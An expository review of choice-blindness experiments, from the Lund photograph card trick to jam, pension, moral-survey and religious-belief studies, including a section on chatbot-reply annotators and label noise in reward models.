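# Choice blindness: how people defend choices and opinions they never gave

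## The first experiment and the ideas behind it

Choice blindness is a person's failure to object when someone attributes to them a choice they did not make or an answer they did not give. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden introduced the term in 2005, and most experiments since then have used their method. A participant picks one of two things or answers a question. The experimenter secretly changes the choice or answer, shows the participant the changed version, and asks for the reasons behind it. Many participants do not object, and many also explain why they preferred the thing they had just turned down.

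In the first experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of greyscale photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter asked for reasons. Participants knew that they would be asked, but not when. Three of those six were manipulated trials, in which the experimenter secretly gave the participant the photograph they had not chosen. These were always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs.

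*Choice Blindness*, a doctoral thesis (Johansson, 2006), describes the method, a card trick that the Lund group learned from a professional magician. The experimenter held up a photograph of a woman in each hand, with a card showing the other woman's face hidden behind each one. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and appeared to slide the chosen one across the table, but actually slid the hidden card. The chosen photograph had a black back and stayed on the black tabletop, where the experimenter's sleeve covered it and swept it into a concealed compartment. About two seconds after last seeing a face, the participant picked up the card and looked at the woman they had not chosen, and the experimenter asked why they had chosen her.

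Johansson and colleagues varied viewing time and the similarity of the pairs between groups. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at each pair. Independent raters had scored the similarity within pairs at 5.7 on a ten-point scale for one set and 3.4 for the other.

### What counts as noticing

Johansson and colleagues excluded two participants who noticed the trick because the experimenter fumbled it. The remaining 118 people saw three swaps each, for a total of 354 manipulated trials. In 46 of these (13%), the participant gave some sign during the trial, however inarticulate, that something was wrong, which counted as concurrent detection. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants concurrently detected no more than 27% of the swaps. Five seconds of viewing gave no advantage over two, though people who set their own pace noticed more.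 The similarity of the faces made no measurable difference.

After the last pair, the experimenter interviewed each participant. The first questions were open (what did you think of the experiment, was anything odd) and later ones were more specific. Finally, the experimenter explained the trick and asked whether the participant had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes went through the photographs they had "chosen" and picked out the ones they thought had been swapped. Johansson and colleagues counted each correct pick as a retrospective detection, meaning one reported only afterwards under questioning, even when the participant also picked out photographs that had not been swapped. Counting every kind of detection, participants noticed the swap in at most 26% of manipulated trials.

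The interview roughly doubled the figure. Some people may have had a vague sense of something wrong and no occasion to mention it, or felt awkward about accusing the experimenter of a mistake. But others, having just learned about the trick, may have looked at a photograph, thought "I would never have picked her", and reported a suspicion they did not have at the time. The interview's opening question, about anything odd, yielded only one retrospective detection. The 26% is therefore best read as a generous upper estimate of what people reported, and the 13% as a count of those who spoke up unprompted. Neither directly measures what people noticed. Johansson and colleagues expected that most participants would have spotted the swaps at once if the task had been to look for them.

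These are also percentages of trials, not of people. Suppose ten people see three swaps each and catch eight of the thirty. The detection rate per trial is 27%, but the share of people who noticed at least one swap could be 80%, if eight people caught one each, or 30%, if two people caught all three of theirs and another caught two.

In a pilot experiment from the same research, the share of swaps detected was much lower than the share of people who detected any. Twenty-two people chose between faces on a computer screen, with five swaps each. They detected 32% of the swaps, but thirteen of them (59%) caught at least one. The other nine missed every swap.

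Somebody who catches one swap grows suspicious and watches the next trial more closely, so Johansson and colleagues also calculated the detection rate without the trials that followed each person's first detection. In the pilot, this correction lowered the rate from 32% to 20%. But it would lower the rate even if suspicion played no role and some people were simply more observant than others, because it removes trials only from people who noticed a swap. The nine people who noticed nothing keep all 45 of their trials, while the thirteen who noticed something keep only the trials up to their first detection, which a rate of 20% implies is about twenty trials in total.

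Counting people avoids this. *Haptic choice blindness* (2013), a study of choices made by touch, recommends the number of participants who never notice anything as probably the best measure. During the trials, 16 of 20 participants gave no sign of noticing with similar objects, and 8 of 20 gave none with dissimilar objects. When later reports were also counted, the number who had noticed nothing fell to 11 and 2. Similarity made a large difference here, although it had made none with the photographs.

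In the 2005 interview, before revealing the swaps, the experimenter described a hypothetical experiment in which someone secretly swaps the faces people choose, and asked participants who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice. Of those who had detected none of their three swaps, 84% said they would. Johansson and colleagues called this "choice blindness blindness". Many of these people were then surprised, and a few disbelieving, to hear that it had already happened to them. The Lund group has used the 84% figure as evidence that participants were not just keeping quiet about swaps they had noticed. The surprise seems to be better evidence, since someone who had silently noticed a swap could truthfully say that they would notice.

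### Reasons that people cannot have observed

The experiment drew on an older dispute about introspection, which means learning about one's own mental states in a way that an observer cannot. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no introspective access to the processes that produce their judgements and choices. People still answer readily when asked why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they consult a general theory about what makes people act and report whatever cause seems plausible.

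Their best-known evidence comes from a shop, where passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The 52 participants favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, often with a worried look.

Another of their studies is more relevant to where the reasons come from. Students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, some with and some without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the effect, and students who had read the scene without it predicted much the same. The readers' reports about their own reactions were as wrong as the guesses of people who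 had never read the passage. Nisbett and Wilson thought people could still be right about themselves, because people who rely on the general theory will usually identify the real cause when it is conspicuous and plausible.

The social psychologist Daryl Bem had proposed a related theory about attitudes, which are people's evaluations of an issue or object, usually measured as ratings on a scale. According to his self-perception theory, people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and its circumstances, as an observer would, especially when their feelings are weak or ambiguous. Nisbett and Wilson recount an experiment in which Bem and his colleague McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions while believing they were free to refuse. The writers' attitudes moved towards the positions they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they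 gave their new attitude as the old one. People who had not gone through this procedure recalled their earlier opinions without trouble.

On Bem's theory, a participant who has just pointed at a photograph and received a card has excellent behavioural evidence of liking the woman on it. Johansson's thesis explains the results similarly, but takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this account, people see themselves take the card, conclude that they must have wanted it, and then work out why. The view still has defenders at Lund. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, argues that introspection relies on the same interpretive mechanisms that people use to understand others.

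The swap avoids a practical problem in this earlier work. To show that a person had given the wrong reason, Nisbett and Wilson needed to know the right one, which is hard to establish. They admitted that most of the influences they expected to matter turned out not to, and they could only guess why position affected the choice of stockings. Their evidence was also statistical, so although position must have swayed some of the shoppers, nobody can say which. Later researchers tried to compare people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of observers. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) recounts that this work stalled because nobody could agree on what the comparison showed.

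Swapping the photographs lets an experimenter identify confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real ones, in one person on one trial. Suppose a man picks a blonde woman, receives the photograph of a dark-haired woman instead, and says he chose her for her dark hair. That cannot be his reason, because the woman he picked is blonde. The experimenter can tell this without knowing why he really chose her.

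We can be certain that a reason was invented only when it mentions a feature that only the swapped-in face has. "She has nice eyes" could be true of both women, and could be the participant's original reason. A few participants in 2005 gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as praising her smile when the woman in the swapped-in photo was not smiling. People who invent a reason when tricked may still report their real reasons the rest of the time. When critics took the experiment to show that all introspection is confabulation, the Lund group answered that their method is neutral on that point.

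### Four questions behind one word

The term "choice blindness" comes from change blindness, people's well-documented inability to see large changes in a scene when something masks the moment of change. A participant who accepts a swapped choice could be showing any of several things, though "blindness" suggests a single failure. The later experiments are much easier to understand if we separate four questions: whether people remember the answer they gave, know their attitude, know their reasons, and hold a stable attitude in the first place.

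Memory is the most obvious explanation for the missed swaps. Participants might never have stored enough detail about the chosen face, or the new face might have overwritten it. They might also have remembered the chosen face well but never compared it with the new one. Johansson and colleagues considered all of these explanations in 2005 and could not choose between them. They could rule out the simplest explanation, that people were not looking. In another pilot, they tracked the eyes of eighteen participants, who looked at the faces both before and after choosing and still missed most of the swaps.

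A more recent experiment suggests that the failure to compare deserves attention. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues had people choose faces with a mouse. On some trials they both bent the cursor's path and switched the faces' positions, so the participant's movement went wrong but the face that came up was still the one they wanted. Participants rejected it in most of these trials. They seem to have been checking where their hand had gone more than whose face they got. In the card trick, the card comes from exactly where the participant pointed, so checking the location would find nothing wrong.

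People can forget an answer they gave and still know their attitude. Someone who fills in a long questionnaire may forget which box they ticked on item nine and accept a false record of it, yet still tick the original box if asked afresh. To learn whether people know what they think, a researcher has to ask them again, because those who accept a false record may only have forgotten their answer.

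People can know what they chose and what they prefer without knowing why. The shoppers in the stocking study knew which pair they had picked and that they thought it the best; they were wrong only about the reason. James Moore and Patrick Haggard made a similar distinction in a commentary on the 2006 paper by Johansson and colleagues. They argued that people generally know what they are doing when they act, but tend to reconstruct their reasons afterwards, using the same methods they use to explain why a tree fell down.

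Johansson and colleagues had roughly matched the two women in each pair for attractiveness, so some participants may have had only a slight preference to know about, and nothing depended on their choice. A person who accepts the other face in that situation has not lost track of a firm attitude. In his thesis, Johansson goes further and suggests that even in an ordinary choice, people may have no detailed prior intention that the outcome could contradict. Moore and Haggard saw less significance in the result. They argued that people hardly care which of two strangers is prettier, and that in so trivial a case it is easier to make up a reason than to accept that one's own action has misfired. They said that finding the same effect in decisions about moral issues would answer their objection.

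## Swapped choices among goods, money and texts

People have far more practice at choosing food than at ranking strangers' faces, and they usually eat what they choose. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tested the swap in a supermarket in Lund. They posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea, and recruited 180 shoppers aged 16 to 80.

### Jam and tea

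Each jar consisted of two small containers glued bottom to bottom, with a lid at either end and a paper wrapper hiding the join. One end might hold cinnamon-apple jam and the other grapefruit. A second jar held the same two jams the other way up. The shopper tasted a spoonful from the first jar. While one experimenter asked for a rating out of ten, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar over while putting it back on the table. They did the same with the second jar. The shopper then said which jam was better, tasted it again and explained the choice. Because both jars were now upside down, this last spoonful came from the jam the shopper had rejected. With tea, shoppers smelled the jars instead of tasting.

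Each shopper judged one pair of jams and one pair of teas, and the experimenters swapped the choice in only one of the pairs. This makes the results unusually easy to interpret, because the detection rate per swap is the same as the rate per person, and no shopper could have become suspicious after detecting an earlier swap.

Concurrent detection was 14.4% for jam and 13.8% for tea, close to the 13% for photographs. Another 6.2% and 6.9% said at the end that they had noticed, some of them only after hearing about the trick. Hall and colleagues also counted people who never reported a swap but remarked that the sample tasted or smelled different the second time, for example stronger or sweeter. These remarks added 12.4% and 11.5%, raising both totals from about a fifth to about a third. The higher count is generous, because a second spoonful of the same jam can also seem sweeter than the first,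 and the paper gives no rate of such remarks for unswapped samples.

Independent raters had scored the similarity of each pair from 1 (very different) to 10 (very similar). The jam pairs ranged from blackcurrant and blueberry (5.1) to cinnamon-apple and grapefruit (4.0), and the tea pairs from apple pie and honey (4.7) to mango and Pernod, an aniseed spirit (3.25). For both jam and tea, shoppers detected more swaps in the least similar pair than in the most similar one. The pairs in between did not differ reliably from either. Even when grapefruit replaced cinnamon-apple, or Pernod replaced mango, at most a fifth of shoppers spoke up at the time, and fewer than half detected the swap by any of the three criteria.

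Participants' ratings suggest that they could tell the two products apart. When Hall and colleagues asked how easy this was, the average answers were 7.3 out of ten for jam and 8.0 for tea. Average confidence in the choice was 8.0 for both. People who had missed a swap gave much the same ratings as people who had received their actual choice, although the difference in the ease ratings for tea fell just short of statistical significance.

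Hall and colleagues also take the confidence ratings as evidence that shoppers were not hiding anything, because doubts should have lowered the ratings. This argument is weak because a shopper who noticed the swap and kept quiet could still be entirely confident in the jam they had originally picked.

Half of the shoppers knew from the start that they would receive their chosen product as a gift. Hall and colleagues expected this to make them more attentive. It made no difference with jam, and with tea only 19.6% of those promised a gift detected the swap, against 46.3% of the others. The percentages imply about 9 people out of 46 and 19 out of 41, so chance may have played a part. Hall and colleagues suggest that a gift might make people less willing to complain or, the explanation they favour, that people with nothing at stake might over-report. The detection rate depends entirely on what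 shoppers say, and under either explanation the gift changed what they were willing to say.

Hall and colleagues concede that choice blindness has a limit, and that nobody would take the wrong spouse home from a wedding. They point out that many choices matter more than choosing a jam but less than choosing a spouse.

### Pension funds

In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) asked people in Ireland to build hypothetical pension portfolios from realistic brochures. Each participant picked three to six funds from a list of ten to twelve, divided their contributions among them, and handed in the form and the brochure. About five seconds later, the portfolio appeared on a screen, and the participant explained why they had chosen each fund. Participants repeated this for up to five fictional companies.

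The experimenters replaced one randomly chosen fund in the second portfolio and one in the fourth. The first replacement was similar to the original in type and risk, and the second was much more or less risky. The other funds stayed the same, so a participant who missed a change accepted a portfolio that was still mostly their own.

McLaughlin and Somerville analysed data from 98 participants, of whom 24.5% detected the similar replacement. The experiment stopped for anyone who objected. Among those who continued, 33.8% detected the dissimilar replacement. That figure rises to 50% of all 98 if, as McLaughlin and Somerville assume, everyone who detected the similar replacement would also have detected the dissimilar one. Even without that assumption, the dissimilar replacement seems to have been easier to detect, since those who continued had all missed a swap already and were presumably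 less observant than average. But it always came later, when participants had more practice with the task.

Participants were 4 percentage points more likely to notice a swap for each extra minute they spent choosing, and 8 points more likely for each extra correct answer on a short financial quiz. They were 6 points less likely to notice for each additional fund in the portfolio. McLaughlin and Somerville used one-sided tests for these predictions. Under the more usual two-sided test, only the effect of time would be statistically significant. Oddly, people who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to notice a swap. Half of the participants had read a warning that employers might cheat staff by changing their pension preferences without consent, but it did not help them notice swaps.

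Independent raters sorted the explanations that participants gave for 115 undetected replacements. In 62% of the explanations, participants described the fund they had originally chosen. Another 20% contained something that contradicted the original choice, and the rest were too vague or incoherent to classify. For example, two participants had chosen the same low-risk fund of American and European bonds. One saw a biotechnology fund in its place and said they had picked it for its European government bonds, while the other saw an Asian fund and praised the boom in Asia.

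The first of these people still knew what they wanted. They gave the right reasons for the wrong name, probably because they had hardly read it. The second gave a reason that cannot have been the real one. Both count as choice blind, but only the second shows any sign of an unstable preference.

Gambles leave less room for vague impressions because their sums and probabilities are stated. In *How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people online to make 63 choices, such as between a 1% chance of winning £400 and a certain £5.20. They then showed each choice again with the person's supposed earlier answer highlighted, and asked them to confirm it by choosing again. For some participants, the highlighted answer was always the opposite of the one they had given, and their new choices moved towards it. This measures how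 far a false record shifts people's choices, rather than how many people notice it.

### What makes a swap easier to catch

In some experiments, but not others, the similarity of the options affects how often people notice a swap. It had the largest effect in *Haptic choice blindness*, where participants spent ten seconds feeling two everyday objects inside a box, such as two spoons or two padlocks, and said which they preferred. When they put a hand back in to explain why, a silent turntable had replaced the object they chose with the other one. They reported 22% of the swaps when the two objects were similar and 70% when they were less alike. In a separate check, nine of twelve people correctly identified every pair that differed, which confirmed that the similar objects could be told apart.

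The 2005 photographs showed no such effect, although the gap between the raters' scores for the two sets of faces was about twice the gap between the most and least similar jams. A general similarity score may be a poor guide to what people remember. A shopper can describe grapefruit as bitter and remember that word, but the difference between two faces is harder to put into words and remember.

Familiarity and interest might also help people notice a swap. Somerville and McGowan (2016), in *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, found the usual effect when children aged 8 to 12 chose between women's faces, but only 10–20% of the children missed the swap when choosing between chocolates. Children who liked chocolate more were better at noticing. It made no difference how strongly they preferred one of the chocolates to the others, or whether they received the one they chose. Together with the supermarket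 gifts, this suggests that a reward added by the experimenter helps little, and that an existing interest in the product helps more. The pension-holders are an exception if having a pension means being interested in pensions.

To notice a swap, people also need to have looked at the part that changes. In *Consumers' Choice-Blindness to Ingredient Information* (Cheung, Junghans and colleagues, 2015), 492 people in the Netherlands rated two cans of soup from invented brands, then received a can of the brand they had rated higher. For about three in five, the new can had a different ingredient list, with additives and their code numbers in place of plainly named ingredients or the reverse. Few people noticed, though more did when asked to explain their rating of the soup's naturalness than when asked to explain their overall rating.

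People got back the brand they preferred, so this is not quite a swapped choice. Cheung and colleagues used the method to find out whether shoppers read ingredient lists at all. People cannot detect a change in an ingredient list or a pension fund's name if they never read it.

Computerised versions need no sleight of hand. Johansson, Hall and Sikström's *From change blindness to choice blindness* (2008) used pairs of abstract patterns as well as faces, and Lund University Cognitive Science's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) mentions a version in which an animated character makes the swap. According to *Magic on the Menu*, a 2020 review of magic with food and drink, the trick works better with a live experimenter than on a screen.

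In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at once. Neither a cash-voucher raffle nor the similarity of the images affected reporting, but people reported more swaps when they were confident in their choice and as the swaps accumulated. Only 10 of the 41 (24%) reported the first swap. Much of the gap between this study's 56% and the 13% reported in 2005 may therefore come from giving people eight swaps instead of three.

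### Judging chatbot replies

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, a program that scores replies, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. This standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether the people who make these comparisons show choice blindness.

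Fifty workers from the recruitment site Prolific each judged twenty pairs of replies. After ten of these choices, they saw a single reply on a new page, labeled as the one they had selected as better, and were asked to give reasons. In four of the ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

Wu compares this with the 13% for photographs, but used a stricter rule than the 2005 study. Wu counted a detection only if the worker explicitly wrote that the reply was not the one they had selected, so a worker who only complained that the reply was poor was counted as missing the swap. The 200 swaps also came from only 50 workers, 11 of whom made all 18 detections. Wu's interval for the share of missed swaps (86% to 94%) is too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent.

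Those eleven workers are 22% of the sample. Nine more raised no objection during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Together, these twenty people are the 40% who, in Wu's account, showed some awareness. That figure is much higher than 9%, again mostly because it is a percentage of people instead of trials and includes answers given after the task.

Wu then checked which reply each of the 200 written justifications described. The raters compared each justification with both replies, looking for content that appeared in only one reply. Apart from the 18 objections, 69 justifications (34.5%) matched the reply the worker had chosen, 42 (21%) matched the reply shown on the page, and 71 (35.5%) were too generic to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". In one of the 42, a worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page showed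 a different reply, which mistook Lucifer for a planet and called it the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker praised this reply's accuracy and cited that detail.

The 69 justifications that matched the original choice resemble those of the pension savers who explained the fund they had really picked. Wu suggests that these workers may have noticed the swap without reporting it. Alternatively, a worker who has just read two replies and sees a page announcing their selection may explain their choice from memory, without rereading the text, and so miss the swap.

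Language models did this coding. Two classified each justification as a detection or not, and their labels always matched. Four others, which were not told which swaps workers had detected, traced where the content came from. After a manual check, three more models re-examined only the justifications that seemed to match the displayed reply. Explicit objections are easy to spot, so the 9% is probably sound under Wu's rule. It is harder to tell where a vague remark about clarity or detail came from, and several models can give the same answer because they make the same mistake. Wu acknowledges that having people check a subset of these decisions would help.

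### Whether missed swaps spoil the training data

The same paper includes an experiment on reward models, alongside one on language models as judges. A reward model gives each reply a number, *r*. The standard formula turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the replies people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

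Wu trained two such models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on a public set of 160,800 human comparisons. In some runs, Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels, so the model learned from the rejected reply as if it were the chosen one. The average lead of the better reply over the worse one halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Accuracy, meaning how often the model ranks a pair as people did, hardly moved at first, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily overlook the damage. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

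Wu also had the smaller reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to a prompt, and used a model trained on the original labels to grade their picks. When half the labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

The experiment with the workers does not show any of this. The computer recorded each worker's choice of reply before the swap, which changed only what the next page displayed. The label in the data is therefore still the worker's own choice, whether or not they objected afterwards. Wu writes that workers who notice a swap and keep quiet "produce the same corrupted training signal", but the swaps in this experiment corrupted no labels. The 91% of swaps that workers missed is not a measure of how many labels are wrong. As Wu notes, ordinary annotation usually collects the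 choice without asking for reasons, so it usually lacks the step where the swap took place.

A missed swap could make a label wrong if a platform displayed the wrong choice, asked the worker to confirm it and then saved the confirmation. Accepting the wrong reply could also change the worker's later judgements, as some experiments with faces suggest.

A more plausible worry is that workers miss swaps because they had little preference to begin with. If so, their original labels would be close to guesses. Wu's workers agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is better evidence about label quality than any swap result, though people can also disagree because their tastes differ. Guessing does less harm than the reversal rates might suggest, because a guess picks the worse reply only half the time. About a third of all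 judgements would have to be pure guesses to reverse 16% of the labels, on top of the errors already in the data. Having the same workers judge the same pairs twice would show how close they come to guessing that often, and Wu lists this test as future work.

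## Reversed answers to moral and religious questions

Moore and Haggard objected to the photograph experiment because people hardly care which of two strangers is prettier. Few people care much more about which of two jams they prefer. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick on opinions that people are supposed to care about. They stopped 160 people walking through a park and asked them to fill in a short survey on moral questions.

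Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree), with 5 as neutral. One group of 81 rated general principles, such as the claim that protecting citizens' personal integrity (roughly, their privacy) matters more than promoting their welfare. The other 79 participants rated statements that applied these principles to issues then prominent in the Swedish media, including prostitution, illegal immigration and Israel's conflict with Hamas.

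### How an answer changes sides

The two-page survey was on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper carried the original statements and hid another set printed underneath. After rating the first page, the participant folded it over the back of the clipboard to reach the second. A patch of stronger glue on the back of the board stuck to the slip and pulled it off. When the participant turned back to the first page, the hidden statements were showing, with the participant's ratings still in place. The experimenter asked the participant to read out and discuss three statements from this page, two of which now meant the opposite of the originals.

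Suppose a woman gives an 8 to the statement that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail and internet traffic to fight international crime and terrorism should be forbidden. When she turns back to the statement, "permitted" has replaced "forbidden". Her 8 is still there, so she now appears to favour surveillance. She reads the statement aloud, and the experimenter sums up her position ("so you do agree that...") and asks her to explain it.

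A rating of *r* on the reversed statement is equivalent to a rating of 10 − *r* on the original, so the trick moves the person's opinion by 2 × |*r* − 5| points. The woman's 8 becomes a 2, a move of six points. A 6 moves by two points, a 9 by eight, and a 5 not at all, so Hall and colleagues excluded the 36 manipulated trials in which participants had answered 5. They also excluded 13 in which the trick had failed for technical reasons.

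Participants read the reversed statement aloud and then heard the experimenter repeat the position it implied, so they did not miss the change because they hadn't read it, as some people may have with a changed pension fund or ingredient list. They could also have objected easily by saying they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The experimenters had told them that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions.

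### How many reversals people corrected

Hall and colleagues counted a trial as corrected if the participant noticed the reversal, either during the trial or in a final interview much like the one in the photograph experiment, and as accepted otherwise. Most people who noticed during the trial changed their rating to the mirror-image number. They generally blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement, and almost nobody suspected the survey.

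| Statements | Concurrent detection | Retrospective detection | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

Hall and colleagues give 8% elsewhere in the paper as the retrospective figure for principles, which would lower that total to about 42%. Either way, participants let at least half of the reversals stand.

Hall and colleagues also report that 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. This figure includes everyone who caught one reversal and missed the other, so it does not mean that 69% of people were unaware of what they had answered. The share who accepted both must have been much smaller, at around a fifth of the sample. Participants accepted the reversal in roughly 145 of the 270 or so trials that remained after the exclusions. If about 110 people accepted at least one, only about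 35 can have accepted both.

People spoke up about these reversals roughly three times as often as they did about swapped faces or jam. A difference in procedure could account for much of the gap. The experimenter put each participant's supposed opinion into words and repeated it to them, while the shoppers only got another spoonful of jam. The gap therefore may not mean that people keep better track of their moral opinions than of their tastes.

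### Who noticed

Participants were more likely to notice a reversal at the time if their original rating was further from the midpoint. The correlation was 0.25 for principles and 0.45 for current issues. But people who had completely agreed or completely disagreed with a statement, rating it 1 or 9, still failed to notice 31.4% of the reversals minutes later.

It is unclear why extreme ratings helped people notice the reversals. People may remember strong opinions better, but the trick also moved extreme ratings much further, which could have made the change easier to spot. Hall and colleagues suggest testing this by moving every rating the same distance, for example from 9 to 4 and from 8 to 3. If extreme ratings still helped, the size of the change could not be the reason.

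Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely than others to correct a reversal. The question was not about any particular issue, which makes this result less surprising, since someone can feel strongly about immigration and have hardly thought about surveillance. Age, gender and time spent on the survey also made no difference.

Political activity seemed to matter only for the current issues. Among participants who described themselves as politically active, those who rated current issues noticed more reversals at the time than those who rated principles. Once Hall and colleagues controlled for this, participants noticed reversals at the time at similar rates for both kinds of statement. The ratings were also about equally extreme, although the researchers had expected milder ratings and fewer corrections for abstract principles, because people can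 always think of exceptions to a principle. The average undetected reversal moved an opinion by 4.5 points for principles and 4.3 for current issues.

Kloosterboer (2015), then a doctoral student in philosophy, suggests that the politically active participants had already made up their minds about these issues. The others had to decide mid-walk what they thought about questions with long and complicated histories, and may have relied on a gut feeling. This is plausible and could also explain why extreme ratings helped. However, Hall and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had thought about the issues before. The finding about political activity is also only modest evidence, because they tested several possible influences and the association was fairly weak.

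Hall and colleagues argue that participants did care, because the undetected reversals were of ratings well away from neutral, averaging 2.8 on one side of the scale and 7.2 on the other. But these ratings don't prove that participants cared, since a person can mark a 7 with little effort, on a first impression. Hall and colleagues leave open whether an opinion that someone can reverse this easily counts as an attitude at all.

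### Statements that are not quite opposites

Kloosterboer also points out that some reversed statements do not contradict the originals. One original statement was that Israel's violence in the conflict with Hamas was morally defensible despite the Palestinian civilian casualties. The reversed version was that the violence was morally reprehensible because of those casualties. Kloosterboer argues that both could be true if the casualties counted against the violence and other reasons counted in its favour.

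That reading is a little strained, since most people would take "reprehensible" as an overall verdict. It is easier to see how someone could consistently reject both statements, by condemning the violence for some other reason.

The statements about immigration have the same problem. The original called it morally deplorable to harbour immigrants whom the Swedish government had ordered to leave, and the reversed version called it commendable. Someone who thinks harbouring them is acceptable but not admirable could honestly give both statements a 2. If that person accepts the reversal, they have missed a changed word but still accept a position they hold. The problem arises only for people who disagreed with the original, because nobody can consistently agree that the same act is both deplorable and commendable.

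The surveillance statement used "forbidden" and "permitted", which are much clearer opposites. If loose opposites explained most of the accepted reversals, participants should have corrected this statement more often than the others. Hall and colleagues found no differences between the individual statements within either group. This is some evidence against that explanation, but they had only about 34 usable trials for each reversed statement and could have missed a moderate difference.

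### Arguing for the other side

Participants' explanations are better evidence on this point, because a person who thought both versions were wrong would have no reason to argue firmly for the opposite side. All but 18 participants agreed to be recorded. Hall and colleagues transcribed the recordings and removed the experimenter's words and any explicit mention of which way the rating went. Three raters, who didn't know the participants' original answers, then read the explanations and judged on the same 9-point scale how strongly each speaker agreed or disagreed with the statement. Some explanations came from accepted reversals and others from unaltered statements.

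The raters agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations of 0.70 for the unaltered statements and 0.77 for the accepted reversals. For unaltered statements, their judgements correlated at 0.59 with the participants' ratings. For accepted reversals, they correlated at 0.71 with the position that the trick had attributed to the participant. Participants tended to defend a false opinion more strongly when it was more extreme.

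Hall and colleagues then had three raters judge which side each explanation supported, and counted only the judgments on which all three agreed. By this standard, 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once, which is roughly three quarters of those who accepted a reversal.

In the pension experiment, by contrast, most people who missed a swap described the fund they had originally picked. The procedures may explain the difference. A saver could give the old reasons next to the new fund's name without noticing any conflict, but a participant in the park had just read aloud that surveillance should be permitted, and could hardly explain why it should be forbidden without noticing the contradiction. People whose original reasons came easily to mind probably corrected the answer, so the accepted trials would include fewer of them.

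These arguments are also clearer cases of confabulation than most remarks about faces. An argument for permitting surveillance cannot explain why someone marked an 8 for forbidding it. The person may still sincerely think it is a good argument, since most people can see merit on both sides of such a question. The experimenter's summary may also have encouraged these arguments. Hall and colleagues included it to prevent misunderstandings, and the raters never saw it, but participants learned from it which position they were about to defend.

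The 0.59 correlation for the unaltered statements does not show that participants were recalling the thinking behind their original answers. They could see their ratings while explaining them, so they could have been building arguments to fit the numbers on the page, as they evidently did after a reversal.

Lars Hall is optimistic about the result. Corbyn, in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, quotes him as saying that the experiment shows "how open and flexible people can actually be". But open-minded people change their views because they have heard a good reason, and the experimenters stayed neutral and gave these participants no arguments. The participants accepted a false record first and found reasons for it afterwards. The psychologist Liane Young told Corbyn that people fooled into thinking they endorse a view will come up with reasons for it themselves.

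### Whether gut feelings help

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has proposed, in his social intuitionist model, that people usually reach a moral verdict through quick intuition and then construct arguments for it. The explanations in the park fit the second step well. The results are harder to reconcile with the first, as Hall and colleagues point out, because a person with a strong gut feeling about surveillance should have felt that the reversed answer was wrong.

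Vranka and Bahník (2016), in *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?*, tested a prediction based on Haidt's model. Participants read descriptions of behaviour and judged whether each was wrong. They later read some of the descriptions again, with the opposite of their own answer attached. Half saw the false answer while reading, and the other half saw it only after they had finished. Vranka and Bahník expected the second group to reject more of the false answers, because they would already have an intuition about the behaviour and would find it harder to reconcile with the false answer.

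The timing made no difference, which is mild evidence against the idea that a fresh gut feeling protects people from accepting a false answer. Perhaps people who check an answer compare it with their memory of what they said earlier, and pay little attention to how the case strikes them now. If so, an intuition would not help much, however early it came.

### Religious beliefs

When the survey came out, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told Corbyn that she would like to see the results replicated with more varied participants and with claims more likely to affect people's everyday judgements and behaviour, such as claims about the ethics of eating meat. Religious beliefs also fit, since many believers organise much of their lives around them.

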